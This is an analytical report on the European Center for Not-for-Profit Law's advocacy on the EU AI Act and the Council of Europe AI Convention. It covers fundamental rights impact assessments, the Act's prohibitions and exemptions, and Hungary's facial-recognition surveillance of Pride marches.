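# The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law on the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

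## What is ECNL, and why does it work on AI law?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is a civil-society legal organisation in The Hague. Its original subject is the law that governs non-profit bodies, including how people may set up an association, where it may get its money, and how it may take part in public decisions. Since 2021 it has also pressed for human rights safeguards in the European Union's AI Act and in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, has more member states, and works mainly on human rights.

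### The organisation

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) registered ECNL in Hungary as an affiliate on 19 June 2003, with support from USAID, the US government's development agency, according to ICNL's *Registration of ECNL* (2003). ECNL's task was to help Central and Eastern European countries write and apply laws for non-governmental organisations, at a time when many of those countries were preparing to join the EU. ECNL moved its office to The Hague in 2018, and in 2021 it became an affiliate of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. Both dates come from EDRi's *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), a profile that ECNL wrote about itself for the network.

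ECNL is legally a Dutch foundation, a *stichting*, with a public-benefit status that lets donors deduct their gifts from tax. It is small, with staff equivalent to 18 full-time posts in 2025 and income of €2.74 million, according to its *Annual report* (2026). The EU supplied €979,597 of that income, or 36%, and the Ford Foundation 22%, followed by the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Oak Foundation and the Packard Foundation. ECNL has lost most of its American public money. It reports that the end of US government funding opened a gap of up to 10% of its annual budget, though it closed the year with a surplus. Businesses provided about 1% of income, which helps ECNL's credibility when it accuses lawmakers of listening too much to industry. However, its largest funder is the EU, whose legislation it criticises. The title of its 2024 verdict on the AI Act, *Packed with loopholes*, suggests that the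 grants have not softened its criticism.

Three of ECNL's staff matter most for its AI work. Marlena Wisniak drafted the *ECNL Position Statement on the EU AI Act* (2021), the organisation's response to the Commission's proposal, with support from Vanja Skoric and Francesca Fanucci. Skoric is now one of ECNL's directors. Fanucci is an Italian and British lawyer with more than 20 years in international and EU law. Her Just Security author profile describes her as the representative of the Conference of International NGOs (CINGO) in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), the Council of Europe body that negotiated the Framework Convention.

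### From freedom of assembly to AI

The term "civic space" connects ECNL's older work on not-for-profit law with its newer work on AI law. It means the legal and practical conditions in which people can associate, assemble, speak and take part in public affairs. The Council of Europe traces it to the freedoms of expression, assembly and association. The *Civic space update* from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also covers the practical side, including whether organisations can get resources and whether anyone protects them from attack.

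ECNL began working on technology partly through protest law. It told EDRi that it had persuaded the UN Human Rights Committee to write a General Comment, an official interpretation, on the right of peaceful assembly, which covers internet shutdowns and online assemblies. ECNL also saw that few non-profits outside the digital rights field joined debates on AI law, because the vocabulary intimidated them, so it set out to bring them in.

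Surveillance is the most direct link between AI and assembly. People in a crowd are normally anonymous to the police, but facial recognition can identify each of them by comparing the faces on a camera feed with a database. *AI and Civil Society*, from CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, lists this loss of anonymity among the severe risks to civic space. A system that identifies every marcher correctly may deter more people from protesting than one that often fails, so a law that only requires accurate software does not solve this problem.

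Another concern is who counter-terrorism tools end up targeting. *Packed with loopholes* (2024), which ECNL wrote with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Civic Forum, gives the example of software that scores airline passengers for terrorism risk. The three groups add that governments in France and Hungary have already cited national security to restrict assembly and association and to widen police surveillance. ECNL already knew of a similar problem in finance, where rules against money laundering and terrorist financing can make it harder for ordinary non-profits to open a bank account.

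Public bodies also use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which asylum seeker counts as a risk, or which judge hears a case. People who do not know that software shaped a decision have little chance of contesting it, and an association that cannot find out which systems an authority uses cannot campaign against them. These uses are less closely linked to civic space than a camera at a demonstration. They concern the rule of law in general, and ECNL's argument here overlaps with that of many other rights groups.

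Hungary is the best documented example of the first problem. On 18 March 2025 its parliament amended the laws on assembly, minor offences and facial image analysis. The joint legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* explains that together the amendments ban LGBTQI+ demonstrations in practice, including Budapest Pride, make it an offence to attend a banned demonstration, and create a legal basis for using facial recognition. Parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public debate, according to ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025).

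The AI Act's prohibitions had begun to apply six weeks earlier. One of them forbids the police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons, preventing terrorist attacks and identifying suspects in serious crimes. ECNL, EDRi, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union concluded that the new laws broke this rule. Zsiros (2025) reported in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, had reached the same conclusion. A European Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that the answer depended on whether the police identified people in real time or afterwards from recordings, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The distinction matters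 because the prohibition covers only real-time use, a limit to which Wisniak had objected in 2021.

Some 200,000 to 300,000 people still marched in Budapest, a record according to ECNL. The threat of identification did not prevent a large turnout, though it may have kept some people at home. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, but their presence does not establish whether the police matched faces live. The authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers. In September 2025 ECNL and its partners asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary. In June 2026 ECNL wrote that the practice was still unchallenged, and that the country's change of government that year gave a new chance of repeal.

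### Two legal instruments

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly to companies and public authorities in every member state, without national laws to implement it. It is modelled on product-safety law, which governs goods such as machinery and toys. Under this kind of law, the maker checks the product against set requirements, documents the result and puts the product on the market, and the authorities can order it withdrawn. The Act therefore centres on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. Early drafts of the Act called the deployer the "user", and so did ECNL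 in 2021.

How much the Act demands depends on a system's risk tier:

- It prohibits a few practices outright.
- It puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, which fall into categories that the Act lists as risky for health, safety or rights. Providers of these must, among other things, manage risks, use good data and keep technical documentation.
- It asks only for transparency in some other cases, such as deepfakes.
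- It leaves everything else to voluntary codes of conduct.

The Framework Convention, by contrast, is a treaty that binds only the parties that ratify it. Those parties must give effect to it in their own legal systems, so a software company has no duties under the treaty until a government creates them. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a method for assessing risks to rights, is also non-binding, and parties may use it in whole or in part. ECNL complained in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) that states' obligations were worded too imprecisely to enforce with confidence. The treaty's advantage is that states outside the EU can join it.

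The two texts moved through negotiation at roughly the same time:

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **July 2021:** ECNL publishes its position paper on the proposal.
- **2022:** The CAI takes up the work on a Council of Europe treaty.
- **December 2023:** The European Parliament and the member states reach a political deal on the AI Act.
- **13 March 2024:** The European Parliament approves the AI Act.
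- **May 2024:** The Council of Europe adopts the Framework Convention, which opens for signature on 5 September.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** The Act's prohibitions start to apply.
- **2026:** The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act and postpones its rules for high-risk systems.

### The position paper of July 2021

Wisniak welcomed the idea of an EU law on AI but objected to its basic approach, which treats AI as a product on a market. Wisniak argued that such a law deals with the relationship between seller, buyer and regulator, and that a person filmed by a camera or scored by software is none of these. Most of the paper's demands follow from this argument, including wider prohibitions and human rights impact assessments.

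The first demand was that every AI system meet minimum transparency and human rights safeguards, with stricter duties as the risk rises. Wisniak argued that the danger of a system depends on where and on whom an organisation uses it, which a fixed list of categories captures badly. The draft also sorted systems by their intended purpose, and since providers describe that purpose themselves, they have an incentive to make it sound less risky. Another reason, which the scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out, was that because the Act harmonises the EU market, it might stop member states from passing their own rules for systems it leaves unregulated.

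Wisniak called those remaining systems "effectively unregulated", which goes too far, because data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to AI whatever its tier. ECNL acknowledged this in 2024 and made a narrower, better argument that enforcing those laws usually requires case-by-case litigation, which had not prevented violations in the past.

The paper's argument about deployers is sound. The draft put most obligations on providers, but a provider in one country cannot know how a police force in another will use its product, or in which neighbourhood, while the police force, as the deployer, does know. Wisniak therefore wanted deployers to examine the effects on human rights before they start using a system and for as long as they use it.

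The proposal offered almost no redress. It gave affected people no right to sue a provider or deployer for breaking the Act, and only those with obligations under the Act could challenge a regulator's decision. Wisniak contrasted this with EU equality law, which does not leave the whole burden of proof on the victim. She asked for an effective right to redress, with resources to help people use it.

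Wisniak's last main demand was that affected groups, especially marginalised ones, have a say in impact assessments, on the new European AI Board and in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The standards bodies matter because providers would in practice follow their standards when checking their own products, so engineers and company delegates could end up deciding how much error is acceptable in a system that affects people's rights. The paper proposes consultation at nearly every stage of a system's life but does not identify which stages matter most. Small organisations with few staff may benefit more from a guaranteed place at two or three decisive stages than from a right to take part throughout.

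### The case for risk tiers

The opposing argument is that duties should fall where harm is likely. A spam filter and a system that helps to decide asylum claims share little except the underlying technology, and a rule strict enough for asylum decisions would be far too strict for a spam filter. Paperwork on harmless systems also takes up regulators' limited staff time and small companies' limited money. With a list in the law, developers can know in advance whether the duties apply to them. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee on AI recommended an approach based on risk, reasoning that "not all AI systems pose an equally high level of risk".

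That last quotation comes from a footnote in ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), a proposal it sent to the Commission a month before the draft Act appeared. ECNL accepted the idea of tiers and suggested five, from low to high, with criteria for sorting systems into them: the product's design, the severity of its impact, the internal controls of the companies involved, how clearly harm can be traced to its cause, and whether victims can obtain a remedy. It answered the worry about small firms with a passage from Human Rights Watch, which argued that a small company with a low-risk product would have less to do than a large one with a dangerous product.

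The disagreement is therefore mostly about sequence. Under the Act, lawmakers decide beforehand which categories are risky, and assessment follows for those. ECNL wanted every AI system to undergo a human rights impact assessment first, and further analysis would then determine its risk tier and the duties that apply. This order can catch dangerous uses that nobody thought to list, but it is much more expensive. ECNL proposed that a regulator or an independent expert oversee the assessments, but did not estimate the staff this would take or specify who would score the criteria and how much each would count.

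In 2024 ECNL gave an argument against its own scheme when it warned that national and EU authorities might lack the money and staff to check the systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category by their own judgement. If regulators cannot check these systems, which are a small fraction of all AI systems, they could not have overseen an assessment of every system on the market. The July 2021 demand for minimum safeguards is less open to this objection than the March demand for universal assessment, because a basic duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and give them a way to complain is a light burden even when the system turns out to be harmless.

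## What did ECNL want from fundamental rights impact assessments, and what did it get?

Wisniak had wanted a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for every AI system. The AI Act imposes a narrower duty, in Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. "Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for much the same rights that are called human rights in international law.

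### HRIA, DPIA and FRIA

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) studies how a project affects people's rights and what its owner can do about the harm. HRIAs are based on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for the harm they cause and deal with it. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes the HRIA as mainly a policy tool. Companies have often used it only after a problem arose, for example at a mine in Eritrea, and they decide which recommendations to follow.

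The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has more legal force, because EU data protection law requires it before an organisation starts risky processing of personal data. In principle it covers risks to all rights, so some argued during the drafting of the AI Act that a FRIA was unnecessary. Mantelero replies that in practice DPIAs cover very little besides data protection. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* finds the same gap in the official guidance. A benefits office, for example, could store its data securely, process it lawfully and still use software that treats migrants worse than other claimants.

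A FRIA has the range of an HRIA, and like a DPIA it is compulsory and comes before use.

### From the 2021 paper to the Parliament's text

Wisniak wanted an assessment to begin by asking whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the technology achieves it, and whether a less intrusive method would get the same result. If the answers were bad, the assessment would end there. The order matters because a legitimate purpose does not justify a tool that does not work. Wisniak objected, for instance, that there was no public evidence that facial recognition helps to find missing children.

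In November 2021 ECNL joined some 120 organisations in a statement calling on the Parliament and the member states to require, among other things, a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before any high-risk system is deployed (Pingen, 2022, *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA*). EDRi and nine other groups drafted the statement, and ECNL was not one of them, according to its own *Calling for an EU AI Act that puts fundamental rights first* (2021).

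ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (April 2022) proposed legal wording for a new Article 28b, under which users would assess a system before each new deployment. They would check whether it was lawful, how it might affect rights directly and indirectly, which vulnerable groups it might harm, how it would affect the environment, and how they would reduce the harm. If they could not find adequate ways to reduce the harm, they could not use the system. Providers of high-risk systems would make a similar assessment.

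The draft's introduction described a short checklist for ordinary systems and a detailed assessment for high-risk ones, but Article 28b applied the whole list to "all users of AI systems". Read literally, the article would have required a shop to assess the energy consumption of its spam filter. ECNL argued that a basic assessment need not cost much, and cited a pilot by Facebook and Open Loop with ten European start-ups. Those were AI companies, so the pilot is weak evidence of what an assessment would cost a small town that buys its software.

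ECNL also helped draft EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), a joint paper by nine groups that limited the duty to high-risk systems. It repeats Wisniak's argument about deployers, using the example of a face-matching system that meets every technical requirement but still intimidates people once a particular shopping centre installs it. The proposal had a precedent in IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms that the Dutch interior ministry had already developed for public authorities.

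The Parliament took up the idea. When its committees debated some 3,000 amendments in June 2022, Benifei called the FRIA "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added a new Article 29a, which required public and private deployers of nearly all high-risk systems to carry out a FRIA. It also required them to produce a detailed plan for reducing harm and barred them from using a system if they could not.

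The Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states, and with the Commission. In September 2023 ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum drafted an open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), which called for FRIAs on all high-risk systems, including those used by the police, and for the findings to be made public. A month later ECNL signed a letter, published by Amnesty International (2023), that urged the Parliament's negotiators to resist any dilution.

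### What Article 27 requires

Mantelero reports that pressure from the Council and the Commission led the Parliament to accept a much smaller duty. The table compares ECNL's April 2022 draft with the final law.

| Point | ECNL's draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All users of AI systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
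| Contents | Legality, direct and indirect effects on rights, vulnerable groups, environment, steps to reduce harm | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; affected groups; specific risks; human oversight; measures if risks materialise |
| Unacceptable impacts | No use without adequate steps to reduce the risks | No express ban on use |
| Consultation | Notify authorities, stakeholders and groups at particular risk, and seek their input | No duty; Recital 96 encourages it |
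| Publication | Publish the results | Public authorities register a summary |
| Police and migration bodies | Same duties as others | Must assess, but register only in a non-public section |

Many private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to carry out a FRIA. A ministry that uses high-risk software to rank job applicants must do one, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software for the same purpose need not. The Act also exempts systems that manage critical infrastructure, an exception the Parliament itself had proposed.

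### ECNL's criticisms of the final text

In its 2024 analysis, ECNL objected that deployers must list possible impacts but have no clear obligation to judge whether these are acceptable or to prevent them. The objection depends on the wording of Article 27(1)(f), which requires deployers to describe the measures they will take "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". ECNL reads this as a plan for responding after the harm has happened.

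Mantelero instead argues that a risk materialises when a deployer designs a use that could cause harm, before anyone suffers it. He compares this to the atomic bomb, whose risk became real during the experiments, before the harm occurred. In his view, a law meant to prevent harm would make no sense if it required only remedies. He adds that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges deployers to deal with serious impacts whatever Article 27 requires.

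The argument from the Charter is strong, but the reading of "materialisation" is strained, because a risk ordinarily materialises when the harm happens. The drafting history also favours ECNL, since the negotiators had a text with a mitigation plan and a ban on use and adopted neither. A court could still agree with Mantelero. Until one does, a deployer's lawyers can defend the weaker reading of the obligation, so ECNL is right that it is unclear.

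ECNL added that, contrary to the recommendation in its September 2023 open letter, public authorities will not have to assess effects on the rule of law. The letter presents FRIAs as a safeguard for the rule of law, but its formal demands do not include assessing effects on it.

ECNL is right about consultation. Recital 96 encourages deployers to involve affected people and civil society, but a recital explains a law and creates no duties. The loss was smaller than it sounds, because the Parliament's version was already modest. It would have exempted small and medium-sized companies and required other deployers to notify certain bodies, involve representatives of affected people "to best extent possible", and allow six weeks for replies.

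ECNL correctly objected that the public will not see the assessments of police and migration authorities, because Article 49 puts their entries in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and the competent authorities can read. Police and migration systems can do the most damage to protesters and asylum seekers. But ECNL understated the problem with private deployers when it wrote in 2024 that deployers would in principle have to publish a summary. Private deployers do not have to register, as Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) pointed out, so a bank can keep its FRIA on credit scoring from the public. ECNL's later teaching module, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, states the rule correctly.

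Deployers must also send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Mantelero thinks this may make deployers more careful than they are with DPIAs, which regulators usually see only on request.

He also identifies a weakness that ECNL's three criticisms do not cover. The Act sets no specific fine for breaking Article 27. Member states decide the penalties and may exempt public bodies from them, as Spain has done in data protection law. Public bodies are the main group that must carry out FRIAs, so such an exemption could do more damage than the missing duty to consult.

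### Who brought FRIAs into the Act?

ECNL and its co-authors wrote in 2024 that "we successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for FRIAs". The idea was older than their campaign. In 2020, a chapter by the EU's rights agency, FRA, titled *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, noted that international organisations, academics and civil society had already called for such assessments. The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe was among them. ECNL's *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022) acknowledged that its proposal drew on work by the Council of Europe's preparatory committee on AI, and pointed to the Dutch model. Mantelero traces the FRIA to human rights and data protection impact assessments, and credits the Parliament with getting it into the Act.

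The drafts still contain good evidence that ECNL influenced the Parliament. In April 2022, ECNL proposed that deployers notify "equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies". The Parliament's Article 29a, as Mantelero quotes it, names the same four in the same order and gives the same reason for notifying them, so the two lists are unlikely to have been drawn up independently.

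ECNL cannot take sole credit for the wording, though. The joint amendment from EDRi and its partners closely matches ECNL's text, down to the same grammatical mistake in the last paragraph, so the two have a common origin. Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal*, a record of the coalition's work, reports that EDRi led the drafting on FRIAs, while ECNL led on national security. Other groups lobbied separately, including Avaaz, a campaigning organisation that circulated its own brief on FRIAs (Avaaz 2023).

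The coalition therefore very probably shaped the Parliament's text, and ECNL was one of several contributors. The phrase "EU institutions" is too broad, because the Council and the Commission accepted a FRIA only after cutting parts of it, including the consultation clause with its list of four bodies. ECNL was more accurate in *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), when it credited "the advocacy efforts of ECNL and broader civil society" with persuading only the Parliament.

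### The 2025 guide

After the Act passed, ECNL turned to showing deployers how to do a FRIA well. In December 2025, it published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution. The guide is mainly for public authorities and includes a questionnaire. AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed much of the questionnaire's content. The guide divides an assessment into four consecutive phases and a fifth, consultation with affected groups, that runs throughout.

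An invented example shows what the phases add. A city uses fraud-detection software to screen 10,000 people who receive benefits, and stops or reclaims payments based on the results. Of these people, 200 (2%) are committing fraud, and the tool catches 180 (90%) of them. It also wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest claimants. The supplier can truthfully advertise the tool as 95% accurate, even though 490 of the 670 people it flags (73%) have done nothing wrong.

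In Phase 1, planning and scoping, the city decides who will carry out the assessment, when, with what resources, and whom they will consult. It also defines exactly what it is assessing, especially what happens after the system flags someone. If payments stop automatically, 490 honest people lose income they may need for rent, whereas most of them may never notice if a caseworker checks the file first.

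In phase 2, the city works through scenarios, judges how severe and how likely each harm is, and looks for ways to reduce it. It should consider more than privacy, and perhaps more than the 23 rights that the Act identifies, since Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that others are relevant too. Suppose 2,000 of the honest claimants are migrants and 245 of the wrong flags fall on them. An honest migrant then has a 12% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 3% for other honest claimants, a gap that isn't visible in the 5% average. The city could keep paying flagged claimants until a caseworker has checked their file. It could also set the tool to flag fewer people, so that it catches 140 fraudsters and wrongly flags 98 honest claimants.

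In Phase 3, the city decides whether to deploy the tool and then publishes a summary. It should compare using the tool with not using it. The tool originally flagged 670 claimants, 180 of whom had committed fraud. If caseworkers checked 670 claimants at random, they would find about 13 cases, which is a real argument for the tool. The stricter setting misses 40 more fraudsters but flags 392 fewer honest people. The choice between the settings is a matter of judgment, and the guide's approach makes a named official decide and give reasons. The official can also decide not to use the tool.

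In phase 4 the city monitors the system and updates the assessment. With the stricter setting, caseworkers should find fraud behind about 59% of flags. If they confirm only 30%, the tool works worse than it did in the tests. If they confirm 95%, they may have begun trusting the software instead of checking its flags.

The numbers can show that such tools wrongly flag migrants, but consultation can explain why. ECNL's module mentions language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing as reasons. A migrants' organisation could tell the city about these in phase 2, when there is still time to change the design, and report in phase 4 whether the changes helped.

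The module also lists signs of strong and weak FRIAs. A strong one for this city would report the 490 wrong flags and who they affect, give each safeguard a responsible person and a deadline, and explain how the consultation changed the plan. A weak one would conclude that the risk is "minimal", discuss only privacy, promise staff training and rely on the supplier's assurances. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds the test of whether the team has a mandate to advise against deployment.

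Much of this goes beyond what the law requires. The city could arguably complete every item in Article 27 without working out that 490 honest people would come under suspicion. It would only have to name wrongful investigation as a risk, describe its human oversight and set up a complaints procedure. The guide is voluntary, so the authorities most likely to follow it are those that already take the problem seriously.

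### The AI Omnibus and the official template

During the AI Omnibus negotiations, before anyone had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), some companies and industry groups asked the EU institutions to drop the requirement, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026). There was also a risk that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would in effect replace the FRIA. The final text keeps the FRIA requirement and lets deployers refer to their DPIA for matters it already covers.

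That concession was a small loss for ECNL, because the 2025 guide had recommended cross-references and the draft of April 2022 had already proposed doing the two assessments together. The delay in applying the duty, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, is more serious. If the city in the example introduces its software in the autumn of 2027, Article 27 will not yet require it to do an assessment first.

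Deployers have also had to wait for official instructions. Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the European Commission department that helps enforce the Act, to develop a template questionnaire for FRIAs. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for consultation on it in April 2025. In its Omnibus proposal that November, the Commission still listed guidelines with a FRIA template as under preparation. ECNL's May 2026 article mentions no published template, which is weak evidence that none existed by then. It is unclear whether the AI Office has issued one since.

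Many authorities will probably do only what the template requires, so its design will matter. Mantelero accepts that a questionnaire can help with planning and collecting information, but warns that it cannot replace expert judgement about a particular system in a particular place. If the template included questions about how many people a system would wrongly flag, and from which groups, it would bring much of the guide's second phase into ordinary practice without any change to the law.

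## Are ECNL's other criticisms of the AI Act sound, and what has happened since?

In *Packed with loopholes*, a joint analysis from April 2024, ECNL and its partners made four other criticisms of the AI Act: exceptions undermine the prohibitions, providers can exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties, national security is excluded altogether, and affected people and associations have too little say in enforcement. Most of the disputed rules would be relevant if, for example, a police force wanted to use live facial recognition at a march.

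### The prohibitions

Article 5 forbids the police to use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is finding missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lists the other two as preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding a suspect in a serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. ECNL argued that these exceptions "undermine the whole purpose of the ban" and could let the authorities identify, harass or arrest protesters.

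The law is stricter than that. Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) includes terrorism, murder and kidnapping but not joining a banned march, so the police may not scan a crowd to find out who came. They may still scan it for a murder suspect, and the software must then check every marcher's face against the suspect's. If it wrongly matches one face in 1,000, officers will receive about 50 false alerts and may stop 50 innocent people. The list also includes sabotage, which a hostile government could define broadly. A full ban, which the Parliament supported in June 2023 according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*, would have avoided both problems.

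The police also need a national law that permits live facial recognition, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

ECNL was wrong to write that the police could also skip the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in urgent cases. Under Article 5(2), the police must complete the assessment first, and urgency only lets them postpone registering the system in the EU database. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) made a milder version of this mistake in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a report that ECNL wrote for the European AI & Society Fund. They wrote that urgency can delay the assessment. Because Article 5 already applies, the police arguably need this assessment now, although Article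 27 will not bind other deployers until December 2027.

The marchers would probably learn none of this, because the police register the system in the non-public part of the database and report each use to the authorities, while the Commission publishes only aggregated annual figures. ECNL's complaint about secrecy is therefore sounder than its complaint that the exceptions are too broad.

The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before searching. If they search the recordings the next day, the ban does not apply, and the Act classifies the software only as high-risk.

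ECNL's remarks on the other prohibitions are only partly sound. It is right that the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, which leaves police and border guards free to use a technology with a doubtful scientific basis. The ban on predicting individual crimes has an exception for software that supports a police officer's assessment, but only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. ECNL left out this condition. ECNL also cited the video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics as an example of biometric categorisation, although the French law that authorised it barred the use of biometric data.

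So far, lack of enforcement has weakened the prohibitions more than their exceptions have. A year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For example, the ban helps the marchers in Budapest only if someone enforces it.

### Self-exemption

Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed high-risk category. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment by a person. ECNL worried most about the last of these, because preparatory work can steer a decision. If a program summarises asylum interviews and an official reads only the summaries, anything the program leaves out will not count in the applicant's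 favour. Self-exemption also releases the deployer from its duties, so the asylum authority would not have to carry out a FRIA.

ECNL did not mention the main limit on this rule, which is that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its provider thinks. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. Software that scores benefit claimants for fraud or asylum seekers for risk does this, yet it falls into categories that ECNL presented as open to self-exemption. The loophole does exist for the interview summaries, but it is much smaller than a reader of the 2024 analysis would think.

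Some exemption also makes sense, because without one, a program that only converts job applications into a standard format would carry the same duties as one that ranks the applicants. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can demand the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

ECNL doubts that authorities have the resources to check exemptions. This is a strong argument for a public register, which lets outsiders do some of the checking. Iwańska and colleagues proposed that associations search the register for doubtful exemptions, compare how providers in different member states classified similar systems, and report discrepancies to the authorities.

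### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. ECNL objected that the EU's Court of Justice requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case. It also warned that a government could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act otherwise prohibits.

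The legal objection is the weaker one. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but the case concerned telecoms companies that an existing EU law already covered. The ruling does not mean that every new EU law must cover intelligence services. ECNL's phrase "rights-free zone" is also an overstatement, since national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind those services.

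The practical objection is stronger. The government could defend the cameras at the march on grounds of national security, but the word "exclusively" weakens that defence if the police also use the matches to prosecute people. The definition of law enforcement weakens it too, because it includes preventing threats to public security, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Ordinary crowd policing therefore stays within the Act.

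But the Act does not define national security or explain how it differs from public security. If an intelligence service runs the cameras and keeps the results secret, the regulator has no easy way to check whether they are used only for national security. A court could examine the claim, but only if someone discovered the cameras and had the right to sue.

Iwańska and colleagues suggested that a member state ask the Court of Justice to annul the exemption. They admitted that this might be futile, as no government had firmly opposed the exemption in the negotiations. The deadline passed in autumn 2024, and no government appears to have tried. Their other proposals are still possible. Member states could pass laws that apply the Act's safeguards to security agencies, and judges in national lawsuits could ask the Court of Justice how far the exemption reaches.

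### Complaints and participation

ECNL wrote that people whose rights had been violated could file complaints, but that associations could represent them only in consumer matters. ECNL was confusing two procedures. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. ECNL could therefore complain about the cameras in its own name, even if none of its staff had been at the march. The consumer limit applies to representative actions, in which an association seeks redress for a group. Iwańska and colleagues explained the difference correctly four months later.

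Protesters can also authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf under EU data protection law for the police. The European Commission's *Recital 170* makes the general argument that EU and national law already provide effective remedies, and that the Act's complaint procedure adds to them.

ECNL was right that the Act requires an authority to take a complaint into account but not to give the complainant a decision. ECNL's 2024 report asked authorities to tell complainants at least whether and how they had used the information. Secrecy makes complaining harder for the marchers, because they need grounds for their suspicion but cannot consult the register entry.

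They would also have to complain to a regulator in their own country. The AI Office has opened an online complaint form for the systems it supervises, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that national authorities handle the rest. A regulator that depends on the government may be reluctant to investigate that government's police. Iwańska and colleagues warned in 2024 that the authorities chosen in Italy and Denmark were not independent enough.

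### ECNL's work on implementation

The 2024 report was mainly a work plan for associations and their funders. Its proposed tasks were to collect examples of systems that each prohibition should cover, press for strict national limits on facial recognition, watch how governments set up their regulators, and prepare test cases. ECNL also published case studies of enforcement in Spain and the Netherlands.

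Work on the first task moved quickly. EDRi's AI coalition sent the Commission evidence and legal analysis in June 2024, and the Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. It is unclear how much the coalition's evidence changed them.

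National enforcement has gone less well. ECNL wanted independent regulators with clear channels for associations. But a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found responsibility "highly scattered", with several authorities in the same country enforcing different prohibitions.

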